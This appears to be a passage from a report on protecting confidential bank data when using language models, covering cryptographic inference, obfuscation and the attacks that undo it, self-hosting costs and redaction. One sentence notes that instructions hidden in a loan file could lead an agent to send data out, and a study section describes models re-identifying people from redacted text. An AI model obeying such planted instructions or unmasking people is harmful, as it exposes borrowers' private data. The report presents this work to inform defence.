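These methods protect the model provider less, because the server in the systems above holds the weights unencrypted. If the AI company rents its machines from a cloud company, the cloud company could copy the model. To prevent this, the provider would have to use its own machines or put the weights inside a TEE, which would again mean relying on hardware. MPC can split the weights as well as the data, although Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default.

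MPC with two outside servers is also secure only if their operators don't collude. If they combine their shares, they can read everything, and the bank can't detect it. The bank should choose operators with different owners, preferably in different countries so that no single court can order both to hand over their shares. Whoever prepares the random material must be equally independent, because they know the numbers that hide the inputs. If the bank runs one of the servers itself, it doesn't have to worry about collusion, but it needs its own hardware and a fast connection.

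Most of these systems also assume that every participant follows the protocol, though participants may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A provider that did not follow it could run a smaller, cheaper model on the encrypted files or make up an answer, and the bank would decrypt the result without noticing.

Zero-knowledge proofs address this last problem. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and later proves that those weights produced a particular answer. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's FlashProve took 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, and that checking the proof took about 21 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) cites 2,646 seconds per token for an earlier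 system and a 7-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs much less computation, with proofs that take about 12 milliseconds to check, but it gives weaker assurance because it examines only a sample of the calculation. These proofs protect the weights but not the prompt, so the provider can read the bank's files unless the bank also encrypts them.

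### Scrambling instead of encrypting

Because full encryption is so slow, several groups have proposed disguising a model's internal values in ways that let it run at nearly normal speed. *Encrypted Large Model Inference* (2025) presents one such scheme as a compromise between security and speed. Other schemes add random noise to the values, as differential privacy does to totals, but the noise also makes the answers less accurate.

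A model's internal values need some protection, because an attacker can turn them back into text. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) did this with values passed between computers that each ran part of a model. In one test, the reconstruction of a prompt describing the filming of a music video had some wrong word endings and punctuation but preserved most of the description, including the director's nationality and first name.

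Scrambling the values may not remove the patterns that make this possible. KV-Cloak disguises the KV cache, partly by shuffling its contents. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) recovered every token from caches protected this way, including caches from a running copy of vLLM. The attack exploits the model's first layer, where part of what the cache stores for a token depends only on that token. Using a known text of 2,048 tokens, the attacker could learn how the secret settings changed these values and then match the values to tokens.

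The attack doesn't recover the order of the tokens, but a language model could restore much of the meaning by putting them in a plausible order. Even in the wrong order, the tokens from a loan file would reveal a lot about the borrower. The attacker has to repeat the calibration for each model and each set of secret settings, so changing the settings often should make the attack harder.

*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) mixes the values for different tokens together using a secret matrix. Values from real text are correlated, which might help the host undo the mixing. If they were purely random, infinitely many combinations of text and matrix would fit what the host sees. To test the scheme, the designers trained a model with about 60 million parameters to try to undo the mixing. This test is useful, but it covers only attacks that someone has thought to try. For the bank, GELO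 might be a reasonable extra layer on top of a contract or a TEE, but it shouldn't be the only protection for loan files.

### Combining cryptography with a TEE

A TEE can do the steps that cryptography handles badly. Maverick, a system by Merbaum and colleagues, has a mode in which a trusted GPU calculates the softmax and other nonlinear functions while an untrusted GPU multiplies the matrices. The trusted GPU hides its data by adding random numbers, called masks.

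If the inputs are 3 and 4 and the masks are 50 and 20, the untrusted GPU receives 53 and 24. It applies the weights 2 and −1 and returns 2×53 − 24 = 82. The masks alone would give 2×50 − 20 = 80, so the trusted GPU subtracts 80 and gets the correct result, 2. Calculating the 80 would normally take as much work as the original calculation. Maverick avoids most of this work by building each mask from a few pieces whose results it has calculated in advance.

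On the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, the trusted GPU spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each output token, excluding the time to prepare the masks, which is fast enough for a chatbot. Maverick also checks the untrusted GPU's results, but it doesn't hide the weights, so it suits models that anyone can download. A competing system, MOSAIC, hides the weights but doesn't check the results.

Bifrost, a design by Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), homomorphically encrypts the data it sends to an untrusted accelerator. A TEE on the processor handles the nonlinear functions and refreshes the ciphertexts, which avoids slow bootstrapping. Chen, Qin and colleagues report that a version of Bifrost reduced the time to the first token by a factor of 15 to 53 for a model with 600 million parameters, but they still project 283 seconds to the first token for Llama 3.

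These combinations let a service use accelerators that have no confidential mode, but the bank's data is still readable inside the TEE, where an attack like TEE.fail could expose it. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrids as a stage between today's TEEs and homomorphic encryption, which it presents as the long-term goal. Two of the paper's five authors work for the company Prem AI. The progression it describes is plausible, but homomorphic encryption would have to become much faster before the bank could use it with a large model.

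### What a security proof leaves open

Kanpak and Unat prove that the server can't feasibly distinguish the bank's encrypted prompt from encrypted zeros. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, so it is much stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks. But it relies on two unproved assumptions. It assumes that nobody can efficiently recover a key from noisy equations like those in the first table. It also assumes that the bank can safely publish an encryption of its key under that same key, which bootstrapping requires.

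If the first assumption failed, a provider that had kept old ciphertexts could read them. By contrast, a single random share in MPC reveals nothing, however much computing power an attacker has. But many fast MPC protocols, including Ma and colleagues', also use cryptographic keys whose security relies on such assumptions.

A proof also applies only to an idealized system. Kanpak and Unat leave out side channels, and a proof doesn't protect the bank if its software picks predictable random numbers or a thief copies the key from its computer. The reasoning can also be wrong. Merbaum and colleagues found that one version of an earlier masking scheme could leak information about its inputs, though its designers had claimed it kept them private.

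The bank could also give away its key by mistake. In the first example, the decrypted result was 2.05, which still contained the random errors. If the bank sent that exact figure to the provider, perhaps to query a score, the provider could solve 90,004 × s + 370,177 = 1,000,205 and find that s is 7. Kanpak and Unat's proof assumes that the customer never returns a decrypted result to the server. The bank's software would have to enforce that rule, or add enough fresh noise to hide the errors before sharing a result.

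## Keeping data at home: self-hosted models and redaction

The bank doesn't need a TEE or slow cryptography to keep readable files from a provider. It could download a model and run it on its own machines, or remove names and account numbers from each file before sending it. Self-hosting means using a somewhat weaker model and paying for machines and staff. Redaction is cheap, but it often leaves enough detail to show who or what a document is about.

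### Who can still read the files

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download. If the bank runs one in its own data centre, the model's developer never receives the loan files, so it can't log them, train on them or hand them to a court. No cloud administrator can copy the memory, and no internet provider can measure the packets. The bank also doesn't need a remote key, as it would if a provider installed secret weights on its premises. If the bank rents machines instead, the host's administrators are a risk again.

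If the bank hosts the model itself, its own administrators have the access an outside host would have had. They can copy the server's memory or switch on logging, and a server that reviews 10,000 loan files a night gives a dishonest employee easy access to many of them. To reduce this risk, the bank could run the model in a confidential VM on its own hardware and keep anyone with an administrator password out of the server room.

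The bank also becomes responsible for fixing flaws in the serving software and may have little time to do so. In an October 2026 report listed on its *Open-weight models* page, the research group Epoch AI describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. vLLM's source code is also public, so an attacker could study a fix before the bank installs it. The bank can limit the damage by blocking the server's outgoing connections, which a self-hosted model doesn't need. This is harder if the model is an agent that can send email or browse the web, because instructions hidden in a loan file might cause it to send data out.

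### How far behind the downloadable models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, he took its score on an index of general capability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models. By this measure, a bank can now self-host a model as good as the best closed model on sale at the start of September. If the bank's rules exclude Chinese models, the best model it can self-host is as good as the best closed model of early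 June.

The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but the bank couldn't have bought those.

Other measures put the gap somewhat higher. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, which it compares to the difference in capability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because public questions end up in training data, which would make some open-weight models look better than they are. The bank's old loan files are a private benchmark of the work it wants done, so it should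 test the candidate models on them before buying hardware.

### What the machines and staff cost

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates what it takes to run several open-weight models on NVIDIA's A100, an older GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Memory needed | GPUs | Hardware cost | Tokens per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 GB | 2 | $30,000 | 139 million |
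| Qwen3-235B | 235 GB | 4 | $60,000 | 253 million |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 GB | 6 | $90,000 | 253 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 GB | 16 | $240,000 | 507 million |

The monthly figures correspond to 176 hours of use, or eight hours on each of 22 working days. A bank that also ran its server at night and at weekends could process about four times as much.

The leading models have grown since then. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte each, they would fill 35 A100s, which would cost $525,000 at the 2025 study's prices, with no room left for prompts. Storing each weight in half a byte would roughly halve the number of GPUs and their cost. With about 1.1 trillion weights, Ergo would need 14 GPUs at one byte per weight, so the less advanced of the two leading models is also much cheaper to run.

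The study compares local and commercial costs by finding the month in which the running totals become equal. Suppose the bank pays a provider $5,000 a month for work that gpt-oss-120B could do. Two A100s draw at most about 0.8 kilowatts, so at the study's electricity price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, 176 hours cost about $21. The hardware would pay for itself in

$30,000 / ($5,000 − $21) ≈ 6 months.

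That estimate leaves out staff costs. If the server takes up half of an engineer's time, at $7,000 a month, running it costs more than the provider's whole bill and the bank never breaks even. If the provider's bill were $20,000 a month, the hardware would pay for itself in a little over two months, even with the engineer. The $7,000 is an invented figure that the bank should replace with its own, but almost any realistic salary would add far more to the running cost than electricity does.

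### Nemotron in NVIDIA's supply chain

A company with a narrow task may not need one of the largest models. In September 2026, NVIDIA and Palantir announced a system for planning supply chains with NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models. Its first user is NVIDIA, which has restricted its use of outside models over privacy concerns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*.

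Every week, NVIDIA decides how many scarce parts to send to each factory. NVIDIA's *From Wafer-Out to First Token* describes an optimization program that allocates the parts to minimize how long they wait for other parts. Human planners consistently did better because they also knew about that week's emails, the weather forecast and what suppliers had said on calls. NVIDIA therefore recorded the planners' decisions, their reasons and the results, and trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion weights, on these records. Training took minutes on two B200 GPUs.

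To test the model, NVIDIA replayed past decisions, giving it only the information available on the day.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy averaged over types of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning, before training on the records | 17.5% | Not given |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, more than ten times larger | 55.5% | 42.0% |
| Lightning, after training on the records | 86.7% | 58.6% |

The last column matters because planners cut allocations far more often than they raise them. If 85 of 100 decisions were cuts, a program that always answered "cut" would be 85% accurate but get the other 15 wrong. The trained model does better, but 58.6% suggests it still gets many of the rarer decisions wrong. NVIDIA adds that forecasting production risks remained difficult, and planners still make the final decision.

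StorageReview's *Palantir and NVIDIA Deploy a Sovereign Nemotron Supply Chain Stack* notes that NVIDIA reported these results itself, using its own data. All three models are also NVIDIA's, so the test can't show how Nemotron compares with Claude or GPT. The results are still good evidence that training a small model on a company's own records can make it much better at one job. The bank could train a model on its past loan reviews, but it would have to guard that model as carefully as the files, because someone might be able to recover some of their contents from the weights.

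The companies call their product "sovereign", but customers can also run it in a rented data centre or a cloud, where someone else controls the machines. The Next Web's *Nvidia and Palantir are selling a sovereign AI stack* (2026) objects that even a customer who keeps the data depends on the two suppliers for the models, the chips, the optimization software and the structure that organizes the data. That structure is the hardest part to replace. The objection is fair for the product as a whole but applies less to the model, since a customer can keep running weights it has already downloaded.

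### How a redaction model finds names

NVIDIA also removed personal details and disguised sensitive fields before it trained the model. A company can similarly redact its prompts before sending them to a provider. Software on the company's machine replaces each name with a placeholder such as PERSON 1 and keeps a list of the replacements so it can put the names back into the answer.

Simple redaction tools look for fixed patterns, such as the digits of a phone number. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a language model that also uses the surrounding text (OpenAI, 2026). It uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion weights for each token, so it can run on a laptop, and a company can redact its files without sending them elsewhere.

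The model reads the whole text in one pass and considers up to 128 tokens on either side of each token. It looks for eight kinds of information: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each kind has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, middle or end of an item, or as the whole item. With one more label for "nothing sensitive", the model scores 33 labels for each token.

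A second step picks the best sequence of labels that makes sense. Suppose the text contains the name Maria Keller, and that each word is one token. The model gives "Maria" a 60% chance of beginning a name and a 40% chance of being a whole name. It gives "Keller" a 45% chance of ending a name and a 55% chance of being nothing sensitive. Picking the likeliest label for each word would produce a name that begins but never ends. Only two combinations are valid:

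- "Maria" begins the name and "Keller" ends it: 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27.
- "Maria" is the whole name and "Keller" is not sensitive: 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22.

The program chooses the first and masks both words. The real version also scores the transitions between labels, and a company can adjust those scores to mask more or less text.

OpenAI reports the following results, counted in tokens for the first three rows. Recall is the share of sensitive text the model found, and precision is the share of marked text that was sensitive.

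| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| General text in several languages | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| Legal and medical questions | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| The same, after extra training on a tenth of the training data | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Personal details with no surrounding text | 58.4% | 81.6% |

Even a model that matched the first row's result would miss sensitive data at the bank's scale. If each of 10,000 loan files contained 50 sensitive tokens, a model that found 98% of them would miss 10,000, an average of one per file. The second row understates Privacy Filter's performance, because that dataset counts only details about the person asking the question, and the filter also marked other people's details. But it still shows why the bank should train the filter on its own documents first. The last row may apply to spreadsheets, where a phone number can be far from the heading that explains it.

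OpenAI says that Privacy Filter is not an anonymization tool and recommends human review for legal, medical and financial work. To mask anything outside the eight categories, such as company names, the bank has to retrain the model.

### A merger memo without the names

Suppose the bank is advising on a takeover and wants a provider's model to review this invented memo:

> Halden Chocolate plans to buy Tarn Oats for €90 million. Halden closed its Belgian factory last year. Tarn, the largest oat-milk maker in Scotland, lost its chief executive in a sailing accident in March. Call Anna Weiss on 555 0132 before Friday.

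Privacy Filter's categories cover Anna Weiss and her phone number but neither company. A stricter tool might produce this:

> [COMPANY A] plans to buy [COMPANY B] for €90 million. [COMPANY A] closed its Belgian factory last year. [COMPANY B], the largest oat-milk maker in Scotland, lost its chief executive in a sailing accident in March. Call [PERSON] on [PHONE] before Friday.

Only one company can be Scotland's largest oat-milk maker, and a web search for the accident would confirm its name. Perhaps four food companies closed a Belgian factory last year, and only one of them has told its investors that it wants to sell plant-based drinks. Anyone who reads the memo therefore knows both companies, the plan and the price.

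The tool could also remove the product, the country, the factory, the accident and the price. The memo would then show only that one company plans to buy another, and the bank could not use any model to judge whether the price is fair or whether a competition authority might object.

Researchers have found the same problem with real companies. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) replaced company names in news headlines and found that related information could be just as revealing. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that found models can often reconstruct masked names and dates in financial text from the context.

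### How often models identify people in redacted text

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often language models can identify people from redacted text. They wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, removed the direct identifiers, and told the models, most of which could search the web, to work out who was speaking. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews.

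They then tested several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had succeeded. The table shows the average success rate across 12 model configurations.

| Change to the interviews | Speakers identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names of people, places and organizations | 62.0% |
| Masking names and paraphrasing the text | 45.9% |
| Masking phrases that a specially trained model considered revealing | 35.1% |
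| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |

Masking names achieved little because it changed only 0.42% of the characters. Kimi K3 still identified 85.3% of the speakers afterward. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of years. False details didn't always work either, since some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so a provider's rules against identifying people wouldn't stop someone who stole the redacted files.

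These rates are probably too high for the bank's borrowers, because Wen and Li chose people who had described themselves online, and a borrower with no public profile would be harder to identify. But the only dentist in a small village would be easy to identify from the job and the address, and a redaction tool might leave the job in.

*SurrogateShield* (2026) reports much lower figures for a different task, guessing the hidden values themselves. In a trial with 100 queries, a model recovered 1.53% of the values behind placeholders and none of those that the software had replaced with realistic substitutes. This suggests that the bank should use invented names instead of labels like PERSON 1. These figures are compatible with the interview results, because an attacker can identify a borrower from the rest of the file without guessing any hidden value.

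### Why redaction suits personal data better than trade secrets

Reviewing a loan file rarely requires the borrower's name. If the application gives an income of €64,000 and the tax return gives €48,000, the model can spot the difference whether the file calls the applicant Maria Keller or PERSON 1. Names, phone numbers and account numbers have much the same format from one document to the next, so a model can learn to find them.

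A trade secret is usually the thing the company wants help with. If a manufacturer asks why a coating cracks when it cures at 340 degrees, the temperature may be the secret, and the model can't answer without it. Nothing about "340" marks it as confidential, and the secret in the next document might be a price or a plan to close a factory. In OpenAI's example of a redacted email, the names and numbers are gone, but the email still mentions an upcoming product launch.

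Tests of how useful redacted text remains fit this distinction. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) removed personal details from legal and medical texts and found the redacted texts about as useful as the originals for the tasks they tried. Wu and colleagues masked companies' names and figures in transcripts of calls with investors, then asked a model how likely each company was to have its credit rating cut. Masking made the predictions less accurate, including those of larger models. The researchers give the example of 10,000 layoffs, which may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer but a good one at a profitable technology company. The model can't tell the two apart when the name and number are masked. Restoring only the numbers, or only the names of companies and executives, recovered much more of the lost accuracy than restoring places did, but these names and numbers are the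 details a bank would most want to hide.
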